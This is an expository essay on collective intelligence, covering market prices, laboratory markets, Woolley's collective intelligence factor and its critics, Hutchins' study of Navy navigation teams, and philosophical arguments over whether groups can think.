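But the simulation is a weak basis for advice about committees. Its values vary at random from one position to the next, so a good position gives no hint of where a better one might be, and expertise has little use. In later simulations with smoother landscapes, teams of the best solvers did better, although a larger pool of step sizes favoured diverse teams again. The solvers also always agree on which of two positions is better, which people on a committee often don't. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models are not reliable evidence of when it does.

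### What the price of tin conveys

Prices coordinate people who, unlike those in the cases so far, are not trying to answer a common question. In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek asked readers to suppose that tin has become scarcer, because a source of supply has gone or someone has found a new use for it. If a mine closes, its customers turn to other sellers and bid up the price. A food company that can pack its goods in something other than tin switches, while a solder maker with no good substitute pays more and keeps using tin. Rising demand for the substitutes pushes up their prices, and people who have never bought tin begin to economise on the substitutes.

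Each person's knowledge of their own stocks, orders, machines and alternatives affects the price of tin only through what they will buy or sell at a given price. The result is a single price, and each user changes how much tin they buy in response. Hardly anyone needs to know why the price rose, who else uses tin or how much of it there is. Hayek thought it significant that the cause of the rise makes no difference to what the users of tin should do. He also wrote that "one single mind possessing all the information" might have reached the same result. He was comparing results, and his point was that no such mind exists.

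A price also leaves out a lot. It reflects what people can pay, not how badly they need something, and the smoke from a tin smelter affects the price only if somebody makes the smelter's owner pay for it. The price isn't always a response to scarcity, either. Traders who buy because a price is rising push it higher, much as an ant colony can get stuck with the worse nest after an unlucky start.

### Markets in the laboratory

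It is hard to use the tin market to test whether prices pool scattered knowledge, because no researcher knows everything the traders know. In a laboratory, the experimenter can decide what each trader knows. Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder did this in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (1988). Their participants traded securities whose payouts depended on which of three states, X, Y or Z, was drawn at random. If it was X, the experimenters told half the traders that it was not Y and the other half that it was not Z. No trader knew the answer, but any two from different halves could have worked it out together. They could communicate only by bidding, offering and trading.

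One design had three securities, each of which paid out in only one of three states, X, Y or Z. A trader who knows that the state is not Y will sell the Y security at almost any price. Another trader, who knows only that the state is not Z, sees the price of Y collapse and can infer that the state is X. Prices in these markets moved close to what they would have been if everyone had known the state. Prices also did so in markets with a single security that paid every trader the same amount in a given state.

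The pooling failed when there was a single security that paid different traders different amounts. The traders had the same kind of clues as before, but a high price could now mean either that other people had good news about the state or just that the security paid them more. Hayek counted it as a strength that a price does not show why it is high, but this became an obstacle once traders needed to learn a fact from the price. Prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a certain event happens, resemble the designs that worked.

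Dhananjay Gode and Sunder showed in 1993 that much of a market's success can come from its rules. They replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers, subject only to a ban on trading at a loss. Together, these programs captured nearly all the available gains from trade, about as much as people did. The programs had to get goods to the buyers who valued them most, but they had no scattered information to combine, so the experiment does not show that random traders could have solved Plott and Sunder's problem. It does show that efficient allocation is weak evidence that the traders are intelligent, and it is not obvious that we should call the auction intelligent instead.

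### Answers without aims

Even a very accurate average has a weak claim to be intelligent. Galton decided what to use the guesses for, threw out the bad cards and chose which guess should represent the crowd. The mean of the competitors' guesses would still have been 1,197 lb if none of them had ever met each other. Averaging also answers only one kind of question, and it produces a number even when the question makes no sense.

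Market prices are a better candidate for collective intelligence than crowd estimates. Traders produce them by responding to each other, and no trader or planner could do the same job alone. Prices also cover an enormous range of goods, but they always address the same kind of problem, which is how much of one thing people should give up in exchange for others. That is breadth of subject matter more than of ability, and it falls well short of Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which requires achieving goals in a wide range of environments.

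Unlike a honeybee swarm, neither the crowd nor the market has aims of its own. If tin buyers lost interest in food cans and wanted only toy soldiers, the price would direct tin to toy soldiers just as readily. Saying that the market wants tin to go where people value it most treats a result as a purpose, the mistake Elster warned about.

A defender of collective minds can reply that no single process in a brain has aims either, and that a group of neurons that accumulates evidence about moving dots has at least as narrow a function as a price. This is a fair point, so averages and prices could be parts of something intelligent. A company might run a prediction market on its own launch dates and delay a product because of the result. But then it is the company that might be intelligent, whose members decide what to ask and how to act on the answer. The way to assess its intelligence is to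 see how well such groups perform on many different tasks.

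## Small groups given an intelligence test

Psychologists already had a method for measuring ability across many tasks, but they had developed it for individuals. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He could have found the opposite, since pupils who studied Latin for longer might have had less time for mathematics and done worse in it. Later researchers confirmed Spearman's pattern many times, and in 2010 a team led by Anita Williams Woolley, who studies organisations, asked whether it also holds for groups.

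### From correlated scores to a general factor

Suppose many people take several tests, and a researcher rescales each test so that its scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. On Spearman's model, person $i$'s score on test $j$ has two parts:

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $g_i$ is the person's level of a general factor, $\lambda_j$ is the test's loading, meaning how strongly scores on it depend on that factor, and $e_{ij}$ is everything specific to the test, including luck. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other and to $g$, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 should have pairwise correlations of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Researchers can't observe $g$ directly, so in factor analysis they start with the correlations and look for the loadings that reproduce them as closely as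 possible.

Researchers usually report how much of the total variation in scores the first factor accounts for. In the simplest version of the calculation, if $m$ tests all correlate with each other at $r$, that share is

$$\frac{1 + (m-1)\,r}{m}$$

In individual intelligence tests, the first factor generally accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variance. Chabris, in *Collective Intelligence as a Central Characteristic of Small Groups*, describes an example in which 111 people took seven tests. The correlations between tests average about 0.23, which implies a first factor of 34 per cent, and the reported figure is 36. Chabris also cites a study of 84 mice in mazes and puzzles, where the first factor accounted for 35 per cent, so a factor of this size does not require anything like human reasoning.

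The percentage is easy to overrate, because the first factor would account for 20 per cent of the variation even if the five tests were completely unrelated. Each test contributes a fifth of the variation.

### Five tasks and a game of checkers

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first of their two studies, they randomly assigned people to 40 groups of three, gave each person an intelligence test, and then had the groups work together for up to five hours. The groups brainstormed, solved visual matrix puzzles, made a moral judgement, planned a shopping trip and typed text. At the end, each group played checkers against a computer. The researchers left this game out of the factor analysis to see whether the other scores predicted its result.

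Every pair of tasks correlated positively, at 0.28 on average. The first factor, which the researchers called $c$ for collective intelligence, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation, and the second for 18 per cent. By the formula above, an average correlation of 0.28 across five tasks already implies 42 per cent, so the 43 per cent largely restates the average correlation. The first factor still exceeded the researchers' threshold for standing out from chance, which works out at about 28 per cent. When they counted only variation that the tasks had in common, the first factor's share was 31 per cent.

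| Group's score on | Correlation with $c$ | Correlation with members' average IQ | Correlation with checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Matrices | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Moral judgement | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Shopping plan | 0.66 | −0.06 | 0.39 |
| Typing | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| $c$ | 1 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

The $c$ score predicted success at checkers far better than the members' average IQ (0.18) or the highest IQ in the group (0.13). But the typing task alone predicted it almost as well as $c$, and few people would call typing a test of intelligence. The task may have been a good test of whether three strangers could divide up a job.

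The second study, with 152 groups, gave similar results. The first factor accounted for 44 per cent of the variation, and $c$ predicted how well groups did on an architectural design problem, while average IQ did not add significantly to the prediction. The researchers also gave the design problem to 63 people working alone. Their IQs correlated with their scores at 0.33, while the groups' average IQs correlated with group scores at only 0.18, which was not statistically significant. The difference might mean that IQ matters less when people work together, but it could easily be chance, because with only 63 people a measured correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.53.

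Across the two studies, $c$ correlated at 0.15 with members' average IQ and at 0.26 with their average score on Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a test in which people see only a person's eyes and choose the word that best describes what that person is feeling. Some groups wore badges that recorded who spoke when. Among these, groups in which a few people took most of the turns had lower $c$ scores (the correlation with variance in speaking turns was −0.41). Groups with a higher proportion of women had higher $c$ scores (0.23), apparently in large part because the women scored higher on the eyes test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict $c$.

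These correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.26 corresponds to about 7 per cent of the variation between groups. They also don't establish causes. Equal turn-taking may help a group use what its members know, but members may also take more equal turns because they are all competent and have something worth saying. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* notes that many people without autism or similar conditions score near the maximum on the eyes test, so the test may not distinguish well between them.

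Woolley's collaborators have found the factor repeatedly since. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (2014), David Engel and colleagues reported that the first factor accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in groups that met face to face and 41 per cent in groups that communicated only by text. The eyes test predicted $c$ in both, although members of the online groups could not see each other's eyes, so the test probably measures a broader skill at working out what other people think. In another experiment that Chabris describes, 98 teams played ten rounds of a game in which people earned money by coordinating their choices without communicating. Teams with a high $c$ earned no more than others in the first round, but their earnings rose faster afterwards (0.33). This is some of the better evidence that $c$ has to do with how people adapt to one another.

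### Twenty-two studies by one team

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The results closely matched those of 2010, with an average correlation of 0.27 between tasks and a first factor that accounted for 44 per cent of the variation. The best predictor of $c$ was how the group worked together, followed by members' individual skill and then the make-up of the group. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) reports that how the group worked together was about twice as important as individual skill.

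Individual skill thus predicted group performance better here than in the 2010 paper, where it hardly seemed to matter. The collaboration measures also have an advantage because they describe what a group does while it is working, which is already close to the result, whereas an IQ test describes what people could do before they met. A football team's passing during a match would probably predict the score better than its players' sprint times, but that would not show that speed is unimportant.

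Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, point out that all 22 studies came from Woolley and Riedl's own research programme and that only about half had been published. They add that the analysis left out other researchers' studies, most of which had reached different conclusions.

### Smart groups or smart members

In *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017), the psychologists Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed six samples from four studies and concluded that no general factor explained much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. The table above illustrates their objection. Brainstorming correlates with $c$ at only 0.38, even though the brainstorming score is part of $c$. Squaring the correlations shows that $c$ accounts for 14 per cent of the differences in brainstorming but 74 per cent of the differences in matrices.

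Credé and Howardson also used simulations to argue that the correlations between scores on different tasks could come from the groups' individual members. Three able, hard-working people will do well at nearly every task even if they barely cooperate, which makes the scores correlate. Once the simulations allowed for individual ability, there was no shared variation left for a group factor to explain.

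In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that their critics had misinterpreted the correlations and that the data did not support the explanation based on members' effort and ability. They agreed that the tests needed improvement. The evidence on the size of the correlations favours Woolley's side. In *g versus c*, an otherwise sceptical review of the factor, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) found that 163 of 171 correlations between group tasks were positive. The factor accounted for an average of 30 per cent of the variation in each task, less than the 50 per cent that some statisticians recommend. But when 85 people took an ordinary intelligence test, the general factor, $g$, also accounted for 30 per cent of the variation, so rejecting $c$ on this ground would mean rejecting much of the evidence for $g$ as well.

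A more serious objection is that $c$ merely reflects members' ability. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, also in 2017, ran three studies modelled on Woolley's. They too found a large first factor, but members' average IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences in group scores, and the true figure could have been 100 per cent. Woolley's correlation of 0.15 between average IQ and $c$ implies that IQ accounted for about 2 per cent of the differences in $c$. On Bates and Gupta's account, smart groups are simply groups of smart people, and $c$ is the same thing as $g$.

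Part of this gap comes from the choice of tasks. Bates and Gupta used tasks like those in IQ tests, such as filling in missing letters. Rowe, Hattie and Munro found that members' average IQ correlated at 0.69 with a group's score on matrices, but at only 0.24 with its total over five varied tasks. The choice of tasks can't explain the whole gap, because Woolley's first study used matrices to test both the individuals and the groups, and the correlation was 0.19. Nobody seems to have explained this discrepancy. Small samples are one possible cause, since both studies had 40 groups or fewer.

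Rowe, Hattie and Hester pooled data from 857 groups and found that $c$ correlated at 0.26 with performance on a separate task, half the correlation from the checkers game. The samples varied a great deal, and all but one came from Woolley and colleagues. Only 366 groups also had usable data on members' IQ, and in those groups average IQ correlated with performance at just 0.06.

Three earlier meta-analyses, which covered many more kinds of group, put the correlation between average IQ and group performance at 0.28. So the correlation of 0.06, which seems to favor $c$, probably reflects something unusual about the tests, the tasks or the people in those few samples. On the wider evidence, $c$ and average IQ predict a group's performance about equally well. Too few groups have been measured on both to tell how much $c$ adds, so the case for a distinct group ability is much weaker than the headline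 correlation suggests.

Every attempt by Woolley and her associates to reproduce the collective intelligence factor succeeded, and every attempt by independent researchers failed at least in part. There are innocent explanations. The two sets of researchers used different tasks, and some of the independent sets of tests were poor. In one, a business exercise that was supposed to combine the skills of the other tasks correlated with two of them at only 0.01 and 0.02. Most of the studies on both sides were also too small to reliably detect an effect of the expected size.

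Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted the scores better than one, though neither model fitted well by conventional standards. The first factor covered brainstorming, matrices and memory for a short film, and the second covered vocabulary. They resemble fluid intelligence, which individuals use on new problems, and crystallised intelligence, which consists of what they have learned. None of Woolley's main predictors was statistically significant, but the correlation with the eyes test was 0.27, almost the same as Woolley's 0.26. A researcher would need more than 110 groups, not 29, to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small. Turn-taking failed more clearly as a predictor, because groups with less equal turns did slightly better, contrary to Woolley's finding. Group scores also didn't predict performance on a new problem,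 ranking equipment for survival on the moon (a correlation of 0.11).

### Memory, attention and reasoning

*The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) is the latest revision, and one which Woolley co-wrote. It reanalysed the same 22 studies and found that three linked factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning, explained the data better than other plausible models. The factors come from a theory Woolley had already developed, which is set out in *Understanding Collective Intelligence*. A group's memory depends largely on its members knowing who knows what. A hospital team can remember a patient's allergy if one nurse knows about it and the others know to ask that nurse. Some philosophers cite this kind of shared memory to argue that groups have minds. Attention is how members coordinate what each of them works on, and reasoning includes how they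 settle on common goals.

Kommol and colleagues found that the model fitted especially well in established groups, which had had time to develop these habits. That is hard to explain if $c$ is only the members' IQ, since working together for a few months does not change IQ much. The finding is not decisive, because established groups may differ from groups of strangers in other ways, including how they were formed.

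The model is hierarchical, with a general factor above the three narrower ones. The three narrower factors are a real claim about the data, but good fit is much weaker evidence for the general one. If the general factor affects the tasks only through the other three, its loadings $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ have to satisfy

$$\lambda_1\lambda_2 = r_{12}, \qquad \lambda_1\lambda_3 = r_{13}, \qquad \lambda_2\lambda_3 = r_{23}$$

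where the $r$s are the correlations between the three factors. Three equations in three unknowns nearly always have a solution when the correlations are positive. For example, correlations of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.48 give loadings of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. A general factor above three others therefore fits the data exactly as well as three correlated factors with nothing above them.

### What a factor can show

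Even a single factor that fits perfectly need not correspond to a single ability. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point about Spearman's $g$ in 1916. Suppose there are $N$ unrelated abilities, all equally variable, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Test $j$ uses a fraction $p_j$, and a person's score is the sum of the abilities it uses. The variance of test $j$ is then proportional to $p_j N$. Two tests have about $p_j p_k N$ abilities in common, so their correlation is

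$$r_{jk} = \frac{p_j\, p_k\, N}{\sqrt{p_j N}\,\sqrt{p_k N}} = \sqrt{p_j}\,\sqrt{p_k}$$

If each group task drew on a random sample of the things that make groups succeed, the expected correlation between two tasks would be a product of two loadings, exactly as in Spearman's model, even though no general ability exists. Woolley's average correlation of 0.28 is what one would expect if each task drew on a random 28 per cent of those things, which might include fluent English, fast typing, someone who keeps track of time, and members who are willing to admit a mistake.

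Supporters of $c$ can reply that predicting performance matters more than knowing what underlies the score. A company that wants to know which of its teams will cope with a new assignment can use the score either way. That is reasonable, but other scores also predict performance. Rowe, Hattie and Hester cite a meta-analysis of 138 studies that extracted a general factor from measures of teamwork, such as how well people coordinated. The factor correlated with team performance at 0.27, about the same as $c$. The researchers called it a teamwork factor and did not need to mention intelligence.

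$c$ also does not show whether a group outperforms its members. Correlations depend only on how groups compare with one another, so if every group had scored ten points lower on every task, $c$ would have been the same. A group with a very high $c$ might still do worse than its best member working alone. A group can also score highly without any interaction. *g versus c* describes an experiment by Michal Kosinski and colleagues in which people took a matrices test alone and the researchers then counted the most common answer as the group's. Individuals averaged an IQ of 122, and groups of 12 averaged 145. This gain again comes from the arithmetic of majority voting. The turn-taking and coordination results are more relevant to whether interaction contributes anything, but they are less secure.

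Groups that do well at one task tend to do somewhat better at others, so the factor is some evidence that ability carries across tasks. An average of guesses or a market price does not provide such evidence. The factor is much weaker evidence that a group has a mind, because the method requires only something that can take several tests. *Superminds Test* (2026) adopts the same general approach for societies of AI agents.

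One study, *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction* (2017), did try to connect $c$ with consciousness. It calculated phi, which some neuroscientists propose as a measure of consciousness, from records of when each member was active in 68 groups of four. Roughly, phi is high when the behaviour of a whole system is more predictable than one would expect from its parts taken separately. Phi correlated with $c$ at 0.40 in groups that met face to face and 0.35 in groups that worked online. This suggests that groups do better when their members respond to each other. It would show that the groups were conscious only if phi measures consciousness, which is disputed, and a correlation with test scores doesn't help settle that dispute.

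Most of these groups were also made up of strangers whom a researcher had brought together for a few hours and told what to do, so they had little chance to form their own aims. Following an experienced team through its daily work is a better way to find out whether a group can remember or reason in any fuller sense.

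## A ship's navigation team: whether a group can think

In 1984 the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins began observing experienced teams at work on the bridges of US Navy ships. He could get aboard because he was a civilian scientist at a Navy laboratory, and he could follow the sailors' work because he had navigated racing yachts. He meant to study how individuals think outside the laboratory, but after his first period at sea he decided that much of the thinking was spread across the team. Hutchins (1995) therefore treated the whole team as one cognitive and computational system in *Cognition in the Wild*, and argued that groups must have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from knowledge of their members alone. Distributed cognition is the view that remembering, calculating and similar processes can be spread over several people and their tools.

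### From landmark to chart

One sailor usually navigates alone at sea, but near land there may be too much for one person to do, so a team takes over. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe how up to ten people fixed the position of a helicopter carrier in San Diego harbour, usually every three minutes. A bearing taker stood on each side of the ship with a telescopic sight whose scale was linked to the gyrocompass, which points to true north. At a signal over the intercom, the two bearing takers sighted three landmarks between them and read off the direction of each in degrees. A recorder wrote the numbers in a log and repeated them aloud. The plotter then used a tool like a protractor to draw a line on the chart through each landmark at the reported angle, and the lines met at the ship's position.

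Two lines are enough to give a position, and a third helps expose mistakes. In practice the three lines form a small triangle, which grows if one of the bearings is wrong. When a bearing is off by an angle $\varepsilon$ and the landmark is a distance $d$ away, the line misses the ship by $d \sin \varepsilon$. For a landmark two nautical miles away, an error of one degree shifts the line by about 65 metres. Misreading 217 as 227 shifts it by about 640 metres, which a plotter will notice at once. But the plotter cannot tell from the triangle which bearing is wrong, so it helps to know what kinds of mistakes bearing takers make.

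Plotters usually know how bearings are taken, because they used to take them themselves. According to Seifert and Hutchins in *Learning from Error*, sailors start with the simplest jobs and move up along the same route that the information takes. A bearing taker may see a bearing as just three digits on a scale, which the plotter has to turn back into a direction. Sailors also overhear each other and correct mistakes outside their own jobs. Seifert and Hutchins saw surprisingly many errors on the ships they studied, but the teams caught virtually all of them. Hutchins had argued in an earlier paper, summarised in AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, that this distribution of knowledge keeps the system working when one component fails.

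Dividing the work also has drawbacks. A bearing taker who thinks only about digits will pass on a reading that anyone thinking about directions would recognise as impossible. Seifert and Hutchins suggested showing bearing takers the full circle of directions instead of the small part of the scale visible in the sight. Hutchins also found, in computer simulations of communicating networks, that more communication could make a group do worse.

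No one on the bridge follows everything that is going on. But the sociologist Bruno Latour, reviewing the book in the same symposium, went too far in concluding that thinking is a property of the team and that it makes no sense for any sailor to say "I compute". Individual sailors' thinking is part of how the team works, and a theory of the team has to include it. In one incident, a ship lay due west of its harbour at noon, and someone asked a novice how far west it could go and still be back by four. The novice measured four hours' sailing from the harbour, forgetting the return trip. If the harbour was an hour away, for example, the ship could sail west for only an hour and a half, because it would need two and a half hours to get back. An experienced sailor worked out what the novice had done wrong and corrected him.

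### When the gyrocompass failed

Hutchins's most striking evidence comes from a breakdown. While a ship was entering harbour it lost power, and the gyrocompass failed. The bearing takers could then measure only a relative bearing, the angle between the ship's bow and a landmark. To turn this into a true bearing, someone has to add the heading shown by the magnetic compass, the compass's deviation (an error caused by the ship's own metal) and the local variation between magnetic and true north:

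$$\text{true bearing} = \text{relative bearing} + \text{compass heading} + \text{deviation} + \text{variation}$$

Suppose the compass heading is 20°, the deviation 2° and the variation 14°. A landmark 90° to the right of the bow then has a true bearing of 126°, the sum of the four angles. Doing the whole sum for three landmarks takes nine additions. But the compass heading, deviation and variation are the same for every landmark. If someone adds them once, to get a true heading of 36°, the fix takes only five additions, and one person can work out the true heading while another finishes the bearings.

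Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, reports that the team settled into a stable arrangement after a rather chaotic search, without an officer organising it. The arrangement was much like one a good designer would have chosen. The sailors thought out some parts of it deliberately, but the division of mental labour arose as each adapted to what seemed to be the demands of their own job. Hutchins concluded that the solution was "discovered by the organization itself" before any participant discovered it.

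The observation is remarkable, but one can accept it without accepting that description. Like Hayek's path through the wood, the arrangement was useful although nobody designed it. Unlike Hayek's walkers, the sailors were all trying to solve the same problem, and would presumably have kept changing what they did until they got usable positions. That explains why they ended up with a workable arrangement, but it does not follow that anything recognised it as a solution before a sailor did. This was also a single incident, and another crew might have settled into a bad arrangement and kept it.

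### Remembering who knows what

A hospital team can recall a patient's allergy if its members know which nurse to ask. Psychologists call this transactive memory. Daniel Wegner developed the idea in the 1980s and called his 1986 chapter on it an analysis of "the group mind".

Diane Wei Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote tested the idea in 1995 by teaching people to assemble a radio. Some trained in groups of three and others alone. A week later, those who had trained together worked with the same partners, while those who had trained alone joined new groups of three. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. Videotapes suggested that this was mainly because they had developed a transactive memory, in which members specialised in different parts of the job and trusted each other's expertise.

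The experiment is good evidence that a group's performance depends on more than what each member has learned, because everyone had been taught to do the same job. It does not settle whether the group itself remembered anything, which philosophers have debated at length.

### The case for group cognition

Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010), in *Recognizing group cognition*, tried to settle whether a group can think, without first defining the mind. They proposed asking whether groups also have the capacities that psychologists already study in individuals, such as memory and problem solving. On their account, a memory system must store information from experience, retrieve it later and use it to deal better with related situations. A radio team that has trained together does all of this, so it has a memory, whatever one thinks about group minds.

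One of their three examples of group problem solving is the network of paths that people wear across a lawn. Suppose four buildings stand at the corners of a 100-metre square. Connecting them along three sides takes 300 metres of path, and connecting them along the two diagonals takes 283. The shortest possible network, which has two junctions in the middle, takes 273. Finding the shortest network is mathematically hard when there are many points, but under the right conditions, walkers who prefer short routes and trodden ground produce good approximations without being aware of the problem.

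In another example, people linked in a network each try to choose a colour different from all their neighbours' colours. Groups could solve this faster when members saw only their immediate neighbours' colours than when they saw more. Theiner and colleagues argued that if the group's ability simply followed from its members' abilities, the extra information should have helped.

The last example is a game played by 106 people in 18 groups. A computer chose a target between 51 and 100, each player entered a number from 0 to 50, and the group tried to make the total match the target. If five players are 10 short and each of them adds 10, they overshoot by 40. Over many rounds, some players came to react strongly to feedback while others held steady, and this division of roles helped their groups improve. But larger groups did worse than smaller ones, and a lone player who was told the exact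 shortfall would need two rounds at most. The game shows that interaction can organise a group, but not that the group outperforms its members.

These examples rest on a principle of parity. If a group performs a task through a process that we would call cognitive in one person's head, then the group is carrying out that cognitive process. Theiner and colleagues also argued that anyone who rules out group cognition in advance must explain why cognition should be limited to individuals.

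The philosopher Bryce Huebner set a stricter condition in a 2014 book. A group has a mind only if specialised parts are integrated so that the whole behaves flexibly and pursues goals. Huebner thinks that some groups meet this condition, but that their minds are closer to a bee colony's than to a person's. *Macrocognition*, Wringe's review of the book, lists several cases that Huebner excludes, including organisations that merely carry out the aims of a few powerful people and groups whose collective behaviour arises from simple rules that individuals follow. Huebner argued that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had no collective mind because it was set up to achieve Robert Oppenheimer's goals.

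These restrictions make the thesis more credible, and they exclude the paths on the lawn. How they apply to the ship is less clear. The Navy designed the bridge team to serve its commanders, which counts against it, but nobody designed the division of labour that followed the breakdown. Bees are also an awkward comparison, since scouts choose a nest by following fairly simple rules. Huebner can reply that a colony, unlike people walking across grass, divides its labour and can respond to new conditions, but then following simple rules can't be what disqualifies the walkers.

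### Does the group add anything?

Robert Rupert, a philosopher of cognitive science, asks whether a group's mental states explain anything that the members' states do not. In *Against Group Cognitive States*, he considers the statement that Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system. Suppose the company hires Sally. Committee members discussed her application and voted, and somebody sent her a letter. Once we know what these people thought and did, and which documents they used, adding an intention of Microsoft's own explains nothing further. The same reasoning applies to the ship. The sailors' perceptions and habits, together with their messages, sights and charts, seem enough to explain how the ship's position got onto the chart.

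An obvious objection is that the same argument would abolish people's beliefs along with Microsoft's, since neuroscientists could in principle explain everything a person does by the activity of neurons. Rupert answers first that each of us has first-person evidence of having some mental states, while nobody has such evidence about a company. His more important answer is that explaining behavior by neurons instead of beliefs means giving up psychology for another science, which may be unable to capture the patterns that psychology finds. Explaining what Microsoft does by its employees' intentions is still psychology, with one fewer intention.

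This is a strong argument, although Rupert's own example of collective problem solving makes it look easier than it is. If 80 per cent of the food is at one site and 20 per cent at another, a population of birds often divides itself between the sites in about the same proportions. Each bird tends to visit a site in proportion to the food it has found there, so adding up the behaviour of individual birds gives the distribution of the population. The success of a bearing taker, a recorder and a plotter can't be explained by adding up what each one does, because it depends on who passes what to whom. Rupert can include those relations in the explanation, but a defender of group cognition will say that describing how the members are organised is describing the group.

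Kirk Ludwig attacks the step from what a group does to what a group is. As Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, points out, the sentence "We lifted a piano" can mean two things. Let $G$ be the group, $x$ a member and $e$ an event in which a piano goes up. If each member lifted a piano separately, then

$$\forall x \in G\;\; \exists e\; [\,x \text{ is an agent of } e\,]$$

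If they lifted one together, then

$$\exists e\;\; \forall x \in G\; [\,x \text{ is an agent of } e\,]$$

The two statements differ only in the order of "every member" and "some event". The first allows a different event for each person, while the second describes a single event with many agents. Neither requires an agent beyond the members. Ludwig holds that "We solved the problem" works the same way, and by extension so does "We fixed the ship's position". The same applies to the radio team, whose members stored the knowledge, prompted one another and used what they were told. Ludwig thinks a group memory would explain nothing more.

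Being able to do what none of its members can is not enough to show that a group thinks. Ludwig imagines people who work on a problem one after another, each devoting a lifetime to it and building on the last person's results. Together they solve it, which none of them could have done alone, but they are never alive at the same time, and at any moment the only thinking is in one person's head.

Ludwig argues that the principle of parity is either false or useless. If two processes count as the same whenever they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, the principle does imply that groups think, but only on the assumption that what happens in between is irrelevant to whether something is thinking, which few philosophers now believe. If the steps in between must match as well, we need to know already whether those steps are cognitive, and imagining them inside a head does not help us find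 out.

Ludwig denies that the walkers on the lawn solve any problem, because none of them represents it or tries to solve it. Whatever paths appear, somebody could think of a goal they happen to serve. Similarly, someone who stumbles on buried treasure during a walk has not solved the problem of how to pay the mortgage.

Ludwig's arguments show that the examples fail to prove group cognition, not that groups cannot think, and he accepts that a group could in principle have a mind. Rupert also treats the question as empirical. Neither rules out group minds in advance, so the demand that sceptics explain why cognition is confined to one level does not apply to either of them.

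### Being connected and being part

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa raised another objection, originally against the claim that a person's mind can extend into a notebook or a phone. They argued that its defenders mistake being causally coupled to a mind for being part of one. On a ship, a lighthouse on the shore is as necessary to the fix as the sailor who sights it, and the reading would change if it vanished, but nobody thinks the lighthouse is part of a thinking thing. Rupert makes the same point with a tree, which can help cause intelligent remarks about trees from a botanist looking at it without being in a cognitive state itself.

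Theiner and colleagues maintain that their account escapes the charge, and for the members of a group they have a good case. Nobody disputes that a plotter is part of the navigation team, so the only question is whether what the team does counts as cognition. A notebook, by contrast, starts outside the person, and someone has to show that it has become part of that person's mind. It is harder to decide whether charts and logs are part of the team's mind. The sailors write on them and read from them throughout the process, which distinguishes them from the lighthouse. But a sailor also adjusts and reads a sight, and frequent use alone does not show that something is part of a mind.

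Rupert's own criterion would settle such cases. Under it, a state is cognitive if it belongs to a mechanism in a fairly lasting, integrated set of mechanisms that produces intelligent behaviour. A person's perception, memory and control of movement form such a set. The bridge team is at best a marginal case, because it assembles for difficult waters and hands over to one sailor in the open sea. But the routine lasts much longer than any crew, and experienced sailors keep teaching it to new ones.

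### What makes a process cognitive

The two sides mostly agree about what happens on the bridge but disagree about what makes a process cognitive. Theiner and colleagues count a group's process as cognitive if it does the job that memory or problem solving does in a person, and if describing the group in psychological terms helps researchers explain its behaviour. Ludwig requires the group itself to represent the problem and try to solve it. A pencil mark on a chart represents the ship's position because sailors use it that way, much as a word on a page has meaning for its readers but not for the paper.

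Theiner's complaint about anthropocentric bias is that if sceptics take their standard from human minds, groups will fail it for reasons that may have nothing to do with cognition. The complaint has some force against *Group Minds and Natural Kinds* (2019), where Rupert asks whether group states belong to the same natural kind as human ones, meaning a category that reflects a real division in nature. Two different minerals are both called jade, and "belief" might likewise refer to two different things in a person and a court. Among the differences Rupert lists is that groups don't learn alphabet songs or arrange to meet for coffee, but honeybees don't do these things either.

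But Rupert also allows that there could be a broad kind, cognition, with human and group varieties, and that cognition in a single individual can be decentralised. He wants evidence that the varieties have something substantial in common, and he is pessimistic about finding it. This is a difficulty for defenders of group minds, because a group's beliefs look redundant if they are the same kind of thing as its members' beliefs, and if they are a different kind, it is unclear why we should call them beliefs. Theiner's complaint is a good reason not to insist on a human standard, but it does not provide another standard.

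A useful description of a group as solving a problem may not be enough to show that the group thinks. Hutchins applied a single description of the navigation problem to Western crews and to Micronesian navigators, who find their way by stars and islands without charts. The description captures a real pattern that one would miss by describing only what particular sailors think. But satellite receivers also calculate positions, and few people conclude that a receiver thinks. Rupert notes that the average American family had 3.14 members in the 2000 census, a figure that is true and useful even though no family has 3.14 members.

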